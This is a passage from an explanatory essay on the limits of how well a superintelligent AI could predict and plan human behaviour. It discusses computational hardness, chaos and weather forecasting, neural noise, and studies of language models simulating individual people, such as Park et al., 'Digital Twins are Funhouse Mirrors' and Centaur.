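*Limits of the Technological Singularity* argues that exponential branching limits any planner, but the number of outcomes matters only if the planner has to tell them apart. If 8 billion people each choose yes or no and only the number who choose yes matters, there are 8 billion and one outcomes, and a laptop can go through them in seconds. If only whether yes has a majority matters, there are two outcomes.

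Counting only the yeses is a form of abstraction, as in the poker programs. It loses nothing if the result *R*(*a*, *c*) of the AI's action *a* and the list of choices *c* is the same for every list with the same number of yeses. For example, whether the 7:42 is overcrowded depends on how many people board, not on who they are.

A planner can also save work when people affect only those near them. Imagine a street of 1,000 households, each of which decides whether to recycle by looking only at the house before it. There are 2^1000, or about 10^301, combinations. But suppose a household recycles with probability 0.8 if the previous one does and 0.3 if it doesn't. If the previous house recycles with probability *p*, the next one does so with probability 0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*). An AI can work out the chance for the last house by repeating this sum 999 times. (It settles at 0.6, whatever the first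 household does.)

Real friendships connect people in more complicated ways than a street does. If 30 people link one half of a town to the other, and each has two options, an exact calculation may have to track all 2^30 combinations of their choices, or about a billion. Each additional person linking the halves doubles the work.

Real people also differ from one another. Suppose an AI sorts humanity into 1,000 groups of 8 million and treats people as interchangeable only within their own group. There are then about 10^6,900 possible sets of totals, which is vastly fewer than before but still far too many to search one by one. The AI therefore also needs the groups to affect one another in simple ways.

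Abstraction fails badly when one person's choice matters much more than everyone else's. If one official holds a launch key, two lists of people's choices can differ only in that official's choice and have almost the same total, but one leads to a nuclear war. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre, judged that a report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Nobody could have predicted his decision from an average over the Soviet armed forces.

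An AI could at least find out who holds the launch keys and study them separately. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a harder case in 1978. In a crowd of 100 people, one will riot alone, one will join once one other person is rioting, one needs two others, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, each recruit triggers the next, and all 100 riot. If someone who needs two other rioters replaces the person who needed one, only the first person riots. This change raises the average threshold for joining from 49.5 to just 49.51, and only their exact place in the sequence distinguishes the decisive person in advance.

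### Hard in the worst case

Computer scientists have proved that some planning problems have no fast general solution. "Fast" here means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

In the early 1980s, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that no fast method can find the best move in every position of generalised chess, which is played on boards of any size. John Robson proved the same for generalised Go under the Japanese rules. A faster computer doesn't remove this limit, because the time needed eventually outgrows any fixed increase in speed.

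Hidden information makes planning hard even without an opponent. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning a fixed number of steps ahead, while seeing only part of the situation, belongs to a class of problems that almost certainly have no fast general method. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that if the number of steps is unlimited, no program, however long it runs, can always determine whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability.

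An AI that split the work among thousands of copies with patchy communication between them would still face a hard planning problem. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved around 2000 that no fast general method can plan for even two teammates who share a goal but see different parts of the situation.

Linear programming, a standard fast method, can find a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but finding one in other games also seems to be hard. In the 2000s, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou, followed by Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, showed that it is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. This also weakens equilibrium as a way to predict people because, as the computer scientist Kamal Jain said, a market can't find an equilibrium if a laptop can't.

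An AI can still plan very well. These proofs concern methods that must succeed on every case, including positions that mathematicians construct to be difficult. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is another hard problem, yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one existed. Go programs don't find the best move in every position either, but they still beat the best human players. An AI competing with people only needs to plan better than they do, and the same theorems apply to people.

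But for some of these problems, even approximating the best answer is hard in the worst case, and an opponent can steer towards difficult cases, as the attackers of KataGo did.

### Planning from a few samples

A planner can sometimes ignore nearly all possible situations. In 1999 Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Ng described a method called sparse sampling, which needs only a simulator that can produce random examples of what might happen next. For each available action, the program samples a few possible next situations. It repeats this from each of those situations, up to a chosen number of steps ahead. It then works backwards, averaging over the samples and choosing the best action at each point.

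The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many situations are possible. In an opinion poll, for example, a random sample of 1,000 people gives about the same margin of error for a country of 5 million as for one of 300 million.

But the computation required grows exponentially with the horizon. With *k* actions, *C* samples of each and a horizon of *H* days, the program simulates about (*kC*)^*H* days. Suppose the city chooses between two fares each morning, the AI draws 10 samples for each, and the program simulates a billion days a second. Looking 5 days ahead takes 3.2 million simulated days, or 3 milliseconds. Looking 10 days ahead takes about 10^13 simulated days, or 3 hours, and looking 20 days ahead takes about 10^26, or 3 billion years. The method's formal guarantee requires far more than 10 samples. Kearns and colleagues proved that no method relying only on such a simulator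 can avoid exponential growth in every case.

The size of the population is therefore a smaller obstacle than the length of the planning horizon, at least for the number of samples needed. The AI could plan in months instead of days, so that twelve steps cover a year, but then it would need a simulator that can predict a month at a time. Either way, somebody has to build the simulator, and this is the hardest part if it must contain people.

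### Could a computer simulate everyone?

The most direct approach would be to simulate every brain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts about how much computing one brain might require. His main estimate starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and imitating a signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* discusses a sceptic who thinks even 10^21 is too low.

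Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. This unit compares chips by their peak rate of low-precision (8-bit) operations (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Sales*). An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 of these a second. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts recent growth in this kind of capacity at 2.6 times a year. At that rate, the total sold would have reached the equivalent of about 32 million H100s by the middle of 2026, or 6.4 × 10^22 operations a second.

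| Operations a second per brain | For 8 billion brains | Multiple of mid-2026 capacity | Years of growth at 2.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 8 × 10^22 | 1.25 | under 1 |
| 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 | 125 | 5 |
| 10^17 | 8 × 10^26 | 12,500 | 10 |
| 10^21 | 8 × 10^30 | 125 million | 20 |

The last column is a simple extrapolation, and Epoch AI doubts that leading developers can keep expanding their computing power at recent rates without dramatic economic change. The comparison also overstates the chips' performance, because real programs rarely reach peak speed. Epoch AI checked its separate estimates of how fast chips run AI models and found that Nvidia's GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output on one model, according to ixbt.com's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

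If simulating one brain takes 10^15 operations a second, simulating the city's million commuters would take 10^21. In December 2025, OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which could perform more than three times that many. Processing power therefore doesn't look like a permanent obstacle to simulating a great many brains.

Memory is a bigger problem. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strength of every synapse. If each H100-equivalent has an H100's 80 gigabytes of fast memory, the world's AI chips could hold about 260 such brains. Izhikevich regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step instead of storing it. That works for an invented brain, whose connections can follow a formula, but Ben's depend partly on what he has learned over a lifetime, so somebody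 would have to measure and store them.

This is why missing data is a harder obstacle than computing power. Carlsmith's figures concern matching what a brain can do, not copying a particular person. A computer that met them 8 billion times over might simulate 8 billion plausible people, but it would lack the data to give any of them Ben's memories. Nobody can read the strengths of all the synapses in a living brain. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which took 1.4 million gigabytes of images. They had to cut the tissue into thousands of slices to make it, and a whole brain is about a million times larger.

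Even a wiring diagram of a brain may not be enough to predict behaviour. Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues (2016), in *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, suggest that a superintelligence might be as "stumped" by the details of human behaviour as people often are by much simpler organisms. The roundworm *C. elegans*, for example, has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, but they still can't reliably predict from it what a particular worm will do next. The map lacks much of what matters, including the strengths of the connections and the worm's chemical state at the time. A superintelligence might work out more from the map, but it couldn't use measurements that nobody had made.

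An AI could try to infer Ben's mind from his behaviour instead. If he speaks 16,000 words a day, or about 100,000 bytes of text, a transcript of 40 years would contain about 1.5 billion bytes. That is about one byte for every 70,000 of his synapses, even if he has only 10^14. Many different brains would fit the same transcript. They might still all catch the same train tomorrow, because most of what is in Ben's head doesn't affect his commute. An AI can therefore predict his commute without a copy of his brain, but to predict everything he does, it would need details that his past behaviour never revealed.

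### Knowledge that nobody has collected

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about whole societies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), a case against central economic planning. He wrote that if a planner knew everyone's preferences and resources, finding the best use of those resources would be a matter of logic, but no single mind has this knowledge. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by knowing which steamers would otherwise sail empty or half full. Such facts are scattered among millions of people and change constantly, and statistics leave them out by lumping different cases together.

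Hayek thought prices solve much of this problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

Hayek's objection was that nobody has the numbers to put into the planner's equations, so the economist Oskar Lange missed the point when he replied in the 1960s that a computer could now solve them in less than a second. A better reply is that phones and payment systems now record much of what only the person on the spot would have known in 1945. For example, a rail operator can see from its ticket gates that a platform is filling up. An AI can also read the price of tin as easily as a manufacturer can, so it benefits from scattered knowledge without collecting it. And Hayek was asking whether a planner could run an economy as well as a market does, which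 takes far more knowledge than most narrower goals.

His argument still holds for knowledge that leaves no record, and it is strongest for knowledge that doesn't exist yet. For example, if the railway closed for a month, Ben might drive, move in with his sister or ask to work from home. He has never had to think about it, so there is no answer for an AI to collect. The AI may have to close the line to learn what he would do.

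## How far ahead can a chaotic world be predicted?

Suppose an AI could measure everything that affects a city, with only a tiny error in each measurement. In some systems such errors stay small, which is why astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead. In a chaotic system the errors grow exponentially, so a forecast can be accurate for a while and useless soon afterwards.

More exactly, a system is *chaotic* if it stays within bounds but nearly identical starting points lead to futures that move apart exponentially. This can happen even if the system follows fixed rules with no randomness in them. The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, is the average rate at which the futures separate. An initial error of δ grows to about δe^(λ*t*) after a time *t*. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast fails at the time *T* when δe^(λ*T*) = Δ. Dividing both sides by δ and taking logarithms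 gives

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Ganguly (2025) gives the same formula with an extra constant in *Dual Computational Horizons*, and points out that no algorithm with finite precision can avoid this limit. If Δ is as large as the system's normal swings, *T* is the prediction horizon, after which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages.

The initial error appears only inside the logarithm, so making it ten times smaller always extends the prediction by the same amount of time, 2.3/λ.

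### What a millionfold better measurement buys

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* illustrates this with a simple rule: square the current number *x* and subtract 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the rule gives −1.65, 0.82, −1.22, −0.40, −1.74 and continues without ever repeating. Each step multiplies a small error δ by about 2*x* (ignoring the sign), because (*x* + δ)² = *x*² + 2*x*δ + δ², and δ² is negligible. At −1.65 the error grows 3.3-fold, while at −0.40 it shrinks by a fifth. After six steps, the error is about 37 times its original size.

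Guinn treated *x* as an object's position in metres and each step as one second. He then ran the rule again with the starting position off by 10^-10 metres, roughly the width of an atom, and the two runs diverged after about 44 steps. In another test, the forecast took 49 steps to be off by more than 50% with an initial error of 10^-10, and 74 steps with an error a million times smaller.

The better measurement therefore added 25 steps. Since the error had to grow by an extra factor of a million over those steps, λ is ln(1,000,000)/25, or about 0.55 per step. Each tenfold gain in precision adds about four steps. Measuring to 10^-35 metres, which Guinn takes to be the physical limit, would extend the forecast to only about 154 steps.

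Whether such gains are modest depends on how precisely the forecaster can already measure. If the tolerated error is 1, the formula implies that someone who knows *x* to within 0.1 can forecast about 4 steps ahead, while someone who knows it to within 10^-10 can forecast 42 steps, ten times as far. Extra precision looks almost useless in Guinn's example because his forecaster can already measure atoms, but people trying to predict one another have far less precise measurements.

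The formula also doesn't specify how long a step lasts. The inner solar system is chaotic, but the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that errors in predicting it take about 10 million years to grow tenfold. To know how soon forecasts of human behaviour must fail, we would need something like a λ for people, which nobody has measured.

Some things stay predictable after the horizon. In Guinn's example, *x* can never fall below −1.9, because squares aren't negative, so it can never rise above 1.9² − 1.9, or 1.71. Heninger and Johnson note that the long-run statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable too. But they also describe systems whose statistics drift unpredictably and others that can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start, and societies could easily be like these.

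### Twelve bounces of a pinball

An atom-sized error can matter surprisingly soon. Suppose a ball bounces without friction among three round bumpers, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and separated by gaps of 5 centimetres. Two paths that start a tiny distance *d* apart hit the curved bumper at slightly different angles, and the reflection doubles the difference in angle. When the ball reaches the next bumper, the paths are at least 5*d* apart.

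The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce, or about 240-million-fold in 12 bounces. An initial uncertainty of 10^-10 metres becomes 2.4 centimetres, which is more than the radius of a bumper. At that point nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next bumper.

Errors could in principle be even smaller than an atom's width. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anything can have both a position and a speed, and for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, it would allow errors as small as about 10^-17 metres. But being ten million times more precise would let us predict only ten more bounces.

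### Weather forecasts

People have probably worked harder to predict the atmosphere than any other chaotic system. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues put the limit of useful day-to-day forecasts at about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. A forecast counts as useful here if its predicted departures from normal pressure patterns have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones.

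To see how much better forecasts could get, Zhang and colleagues ran a leading weather model several times from starting points that differed by only a tenth of the uncertainty in current measurements. In the runs that began on 24 December 2015, the forecasts for 15 days later differed about as much as randomly chosen weather for that time of year. One forecast predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe, where temperatures turned out to be more than 5°C below normal. The team estimated that tenfold better starting data would extend forecasts by up to five days, and that no data could extend them much beyond two weeks.

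The formula for *T* has no such limit, because the horizon keeps growing, however slowly, as δ shrinks. The atmosphere may have one because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. Each improvement in measurement leaves errors at a smaller scale, where they grow faster, so it extends the forecast by less than the previous one did. If the first tenfold improvement added four days, the next one day, the next a quarter of a day, and so on, all possible improvements together would add less than five and a half days.

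The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described this mechanism in 1969. Kerry Emanuel, who worked on the study with Zhang, told Penn State that Lorenz had "proved" that forecasts have a horizon "even in principle". That seems too strong, since Lorenz used a greatly simplified model of the atmosphere, and the study says only that a limit "may indeed exist".

AI forecasts take much less computing power, but AI has not removed the limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026), AI models rival the best physics-based ones up to about two weeks ahead, and have recently begun to rival them at about a month on scores that reward accurate probabilities. A month-ahead forecast might give a 60% chance that a week will be warmer than usual, but it can't predict whether it will rain on a particular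 afternoon. AI models can also do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, which were missing from their training data.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), Vonich and Hakim repeatedly adjusted the starting data for GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, until its forecasts for dates in 2020 matched the weather that had followed. The adjustments were about the size of ordinary measurement errors. With the best starting data they found, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. This method can't forecast future weather because it requires the outcome in advance. But Vonich and Hakim argue that if such starting data exists, the large-scale atmosphere may be predictable for more than 30 days.

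There are two reasons for caution. First, the adjusted data reduced the four-day forecast error of a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so many of the adjustments were probably making up for GraphCast's own mistakes. Second, AI weather models seem to lack the rapid growth of very small errors that Lorenz described. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to training data that leaves out small and fast-changing details. If so, a long forecast from such a model is weak evidence about the real atmosphere.

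Leaving out details also improved the forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained AI models on a simplified set of weather equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models that saw all the variables made about seven times as much error in forecasting the slow ones as models that saw only the slow ones, at longer intervals. In Pangu-Weather, the version that moves 24 hours at a time stayed useful for 9.3 days, while the version that moves one hour at a time stayed useful for 2 days, though it also has to chain together 24 times as many predictions. The researchers argue that a model can learn the average effect of fast details without tracking them, and that tracking them would introduce rapidly growing errors. An AI might therefore predict Ben's commute better without a copy of his brain than with one.

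### One extra nerve impulse

People respond to the weather, so some of what they do must be as hard to predict as the weather. In June 1944 Dwight Eisenhower postponed the Normandy landings by a day because of a forecast storm. In April, nobody could have predicted that delay, however well they understood Eisenhower. But an informed observer could have predicted with some confidence that the Allies would invade France that summer.

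Brains may also amplify their own small disturbances. London, Roth and colleagues, in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010), recorded from neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. They estimated that one extra impulse in one neuron leads to about 28 extra impulses in the neurons it connects to. If each of those led to 28 more, six rounds would produce nearly 500 million. Other activity must hold the total down, since one extra impulse doesn't normally cause a seizure, but the exact pattern of impulses may never return to what it would have been.

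*Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* reports a similar result from a later experiment in awake mice. The researchers used light to trigger impulses in single neurons, and activity quickly spread through the surrounding cortex. They could also decode where the disturbance had started, so it had not simply become noise.

Some parts of the cortex are less noisy. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) tracked exactly when a mouse's whiskers touched something and found that responses in one layer of cortex varied about as little as is theoretically possible. Some of the apparent noise in other experiments may therefore come from movements or sensations that nobody tracked.

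### Stable habits from noisy neurons

Noisy neurons can produce reliable behaviour if the brain relies on how often large groups of them fire rather than on the exact timing of each impulse. As a toy model, suppose Ben's brain chooses between the car and the train by comparing two groups of 10,000 neurons. Each "car" neuron fires 10 times on average while he decides, typically varying by about 3, or roughly a third. If the neurons vary independently, the group's total averages 100,000 and typically varies by about 316, or 0.3%.

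Now suppose the "train" neurons fire 9 times each on average, for a total of 90,000. The gap of 10,000 is about 23 times the typical variation in the difference between the groups, so Ben will drive every morning of his life. If the "train" neurons average 9.99 instead, the gap is only 100, and he will take the train on about 41 mornings in 100. A few stray impulses could then decide the matter. (Real neurons share some of their noise, which averages out less well than this.)

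*Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes another way to get stability, using a simulated network with far more neurons than quantities to represent. Many different patterns of impulses can stand for the same thing, so what the network represents stays stable while the individual impulses vary a great deal.

So a small disturbance is unlikely to break a strong habit but could tip a close decision. Nobody knows how often it does. Testing this directly would mean putting the same person in exactly the same state twice, with one extra impulse the second time. Heninger and Johnson say it is also unknown whether uncertainty grows all the way from atoms to behaviour or something in between stops it. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable.

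Even rare stray impulses would make it impossible to predict every act. If they changed one commute in 10,000, an otherwise perfect AI would get about 100 people wrong each morning in a city with a million commuters, though the share of commuters taking the train would barely change.

The effect of a small delay also varies. Ben may leave two minutes late and still be at his desk by nine, in which case the delay makes no difference. But if Ana leaves two minutes late, she may miss the 7:42 train and meet someone on the next one who offers her a job. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that in complex systems a small difference can have a huge effect and a large one almost none. Over decades the small differences surely add up, if only because a moment's delay can change which sperm fertilizes an egg, and therefore who is born.

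### Does chaos stop a superintelligence from planning?

Guinn ends by suggesting that accurate prediction of human events beyond "a few minutes, hours or days" may be impossible for any intelligence.

Chaos doesn't ruin every forecast of human events after a few days. People book holidays months in advance, and railways publish timetables for the whole year. These plans work because they depend on things that small disturbances rarely change.

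A superintelligence would have little to add if people had already found most of the regularities that chaos leaves. This more careful version of the argument could be true, but the mathematics of chaos doesn't show that it is. Weather forecasters extended their range by three days in thirty years and may be able to add five more. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that some researchers had put the records needed to forecast from past weather alone at 10^30 years, but AI models now do it with about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns of change. Given how much was left to find in the weather, it would be surprising if people had already found nearly everything in human behaviour, which they measure far less carefully.

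As in chess, even a small lead can matter a lot. Guinn himself says a machine can dominate trading if it can predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals.

Finally, a planner has some choice about what it needs to predict. Good pinball players avoid having to work out a dozen bounces by trapping the ball on a flipper, shooting it up a ramp that they know will return it, and trapping it again. This keeps the ball away from the bumpers, where its path is chaotic. Quick corrections can also hold some chaotic systems steady. People cope with weather they can't forecast by building roofs and storm drains that work whenever the rain comes.

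Planning around the chaotic part of a system doesn't work if the goal depends on that part. A planner who needs a storm on a particular day next spring, or a particular winner in an election decided by a few hundred votes, may have no predictable way to get it.

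## How well can AI predict what a particular person will do?

Nobody knows how predictable people are in principle, but researchers have measured how well current systems predict them. Some results look impressive, while others are barely better than predictions that ignore the individual. Much of the difference comes from what the system had to predict and how the researchers scored its predictions.

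### Two yardsticks for accuracy

An accuracy figure means little without a baseline, the score of a method that ignores the individual, such as always giving the most common answer. For example, if 90% of a city's commuters drive tomorrow, an AI can score 90% when predicting how they will travel by answering "car" for everybody.

The other yardstick is test-retest agreement, or how often people give the same answer when they are asked the same question again later. People change their minds, misread questions and pick almost at random between answers they feel lukewarm about. If Ben repeats his own answers only 80% of the time, it would be unfair to expect an AI to match them 95% of the time.

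A forecaster can score higher than retest agreement, which researchers often treat as the maximum. Retest agreement is the score that a perfect imitation of each person would get, because the imitation would be as changeable as the original. Suppose Ben answers yes to a question nine times in ten, at random. Two of his answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but someone who always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time.

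### What a two-hour interview adds

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used both yardsticks in a study of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

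The researchers gave a language model different amounts of information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would. They always withheld the person's answer to the question they were asking, and they dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The 2026 revision of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available. On the 150 remaining survey questions, the results were:

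| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics (age, race, politics and so on) | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a model trained for the task | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

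Predictions from demographics were only about one percentage point more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Adding the interview and survey answers raised accuracy from 60.4% to 72.8%, which closed about 65% of the gap between demographics and people's own consistency (79.5%).

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 would make the predictions 92% as accurate as people's own answers, but this kind of ratio makes any method look good. The well-known figure of 85% from the 2024 version of the study is such a ratio, and giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure.

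The remaining room for improvement is also a little larger than the table suggests. If nobody's underlying opinion has changed, a retest rate of 79.5% on two-option questions means the best possible score is between 79.5% and about 88%. The lower figure applies if some people never change their answers and the rest answer at random, and the higher one applies if everybody is slightly inconsistent.

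After a point, more detail about a person improved accuracy only slightly. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a fifth of the transcript gave about three quarters of the improvement over demographics. A standard machine-learning method with no language model scored 72.6%, about the same as Claude with the interview and the survey. That method used each person's demographics and other survey answers, but it also learned from other participants' answers to the question being predicted. Claude did not see anyone's answers to that question, which would matter when predicting responses to a question that nobody has asked before.

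### Money left on the table

In the economic games, participants decided how much money to share with someone else, whether to trust a partner, or whether to contribute to a common pot, depending on the game. Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between the predicted choice and the real one.

Predictions from demographics missed by 0.27 on average, and giving everyone the average choice missed by 0.28. Predictions from the two-hour interview and the long survey missed by 0.29, so the extra information didn't improve the predictions. When participants chose again two weeks later, their answers differed from their first ones by only 0.21, so the errors weren't just due to people choosing at random.

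The model erred partly because it expected people to maximise profit more than they do. Training a model on other participants' choices cut the error to 0.24, but it did so by predicting nearly the same choice for everybody. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a record of what Ben has done with his money might help more than another two hours of interviewing him.

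As with the survey answers, the full record improved predictions of personality scores. The correlation between predicted and real scores rose from 0.73 with demographics to 0.86 with the full record, compared with 0.95 when people retook the test themselves. It seems easier to predict how people describe themselves from other things they have said than to predict what they will do.

Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour, and another holds shares in it. They disclose this and note that they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

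### A less flattering test

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at Columbia University, got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They tested digital twins, which are language models given data about a real person and asked to answer or choose as that person would. Each twin received its person's answers to more than 500 questions, including personality scales, reasoning tests and economic choices. The team then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They registered the studies and outcomes in advance, so they could not pick the favourable ones afterwards.

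The researchers measured accuracy by how close each prediction came to the person's real answer. If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her AI twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 0.83. For each question, they also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones, to see whether the twins' answers reflected differences between people.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
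|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the model's own guess) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than the 0.734 scored by a model given no information about the person, and random answers score 0.629. The difference between using the full record and using only demographics was too small to distinguish from chance.

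The correlation did improve, but 0.20 is still weak. The twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people (0.20 squared). The correlation can also rise without the answers getting any closer to the right ones. Suppose Ana rates her lack of control over her life at 2 and Ben rates his at 4. The model might answer 3 for both when given demographics, and 3 and 5 when given the full record. Every prediction is off by one point, but the second pair correctly shows that Ben feels less in control than Ana.

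The twins were also too similar to one another. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to the real person's. Claude with the full record did better on a similar check in the other study. It agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time.

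### Why the two studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Park and colleagues counted exact matches on the survey, whereas Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, which narrows the difference in score between a good prediction and a generic one.

The two teams also calculated correlations differently. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier version of Park's study correlated the answers across questions for each person. Suppose people rate how much they like holidays, Mondays and toothache on a scale from 1 to 7. A model with no information about Ben could predict 7, 3 and 1 and match the pattern of his answers almost perfectly. But it would predict the same for Ana and Chloe, so it couldn't identify which of the three likes Mondays most. The Columbia team's correlation measures how well a model predicts such differences between people.

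A better language model probably explains less. The Columbia team mostly used GPT-4.1, which is now old, but they also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The highest correlation they got from any setup was 0.23. Nobody seems to have run Claude Opus 5.5 on their questions, so a stronger model could still make some difference.

The difference in questions probably matters most. In Park's study, the model often had a person's answers to other questions from the same survey, and people's political and religious attitudes tend to go together. In their interviews, people also directly answered about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The questions in the Columbia studies covered topics such as hiring algorithms and online targeting, which were less related to anything in the twins' records.

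Well-known experiments can make a model look better at prediction than it is, because its training data may have included descriptions of them. The Columbia twins tended strongly to stick with a default option in a classic experiment, but not in a new one that tested the same tendency.

On this reading, the two studies are fairly consistent. An AI that knows how Ben answered similar questions can predict his next answer much better than one that knows only his age and politics. Its advantage is much smaller when the situation is new to it, or when Ben has to act instead of giving an opinion. Unlike an opponent, nobody in either study had a reason to be hard to predict.

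### Centaur

Another approach is to train a model on a huge number of recorded choices. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected data from 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, every choice and every result. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur. Training adjusted only added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original model, and took about five days on a single graphics processor.

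The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They gave Centaur a record of everything one of these people had done so far, and it assigned a probability to each possible next choice. Its score was the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it had assigned to the choices people actually made, so lower is better. A 50-50 guess between two options scores ln 2, or 0.69.

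Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. A score of 0.44 means giving the real choice an average probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%, and 0.56 means 57%. These are geometric averages, which count confident mistakes heavily. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

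This is an improvement, but it is still far from predicting each act. The probability a model assigns to a sequence of choices is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each step. With a negative log-likelihood of 0.44 per choice, Centaur would assign a probability of e^(−4.4), or about 1.2%, to the actual sequence of someone's next ten choices. If each choice had two options, the probability from random guessing would be about 0.1%.

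In an earlier experiment, participants tried to predict the moves of either other people or an artificial player in four economic games. When Centaur took the participants' place, it correctly predicted 64% of the human moves but only 35% of the artificial player's, much as people had. This shows that Centaur's mistakes resembled human ones in that experiment. People often quote the 64% as Centaur's accuracy, but it comes from this single test and doesn't measure how often Centaur predicts people correctly in general. Its match with the 64% above is a coincidence.

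Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments it had not been trained on. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and Centaur scored 0.51 against 0.61 for a specialised model. Another added a third option to a familiar gambling task, and Centaur scored 0.42 against 0.98.

On logical reasoning questions based on the US law school entrance exam, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92, where lower is better. Centaur's extra training improved its predictions but didn't necessarily make them good. Questions in the real exam have had five options, and if the experiment kept all five, giving each option a 20% chance would have scored ln 5, or about 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

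### What Centaur's critics found

It is easier to predict someone's next choice from their past choices than to predict a long series of choices in advance. Suppose a person picks the left-hand slot machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying and picks the right-hand one 50 times. A rule that predicts they will repeat their last choice gets 98 of the last 99 choices right. But if the rule has only the first choice to go on, it predicts the left-hand machine every time and gets the last 50 choices wrong.

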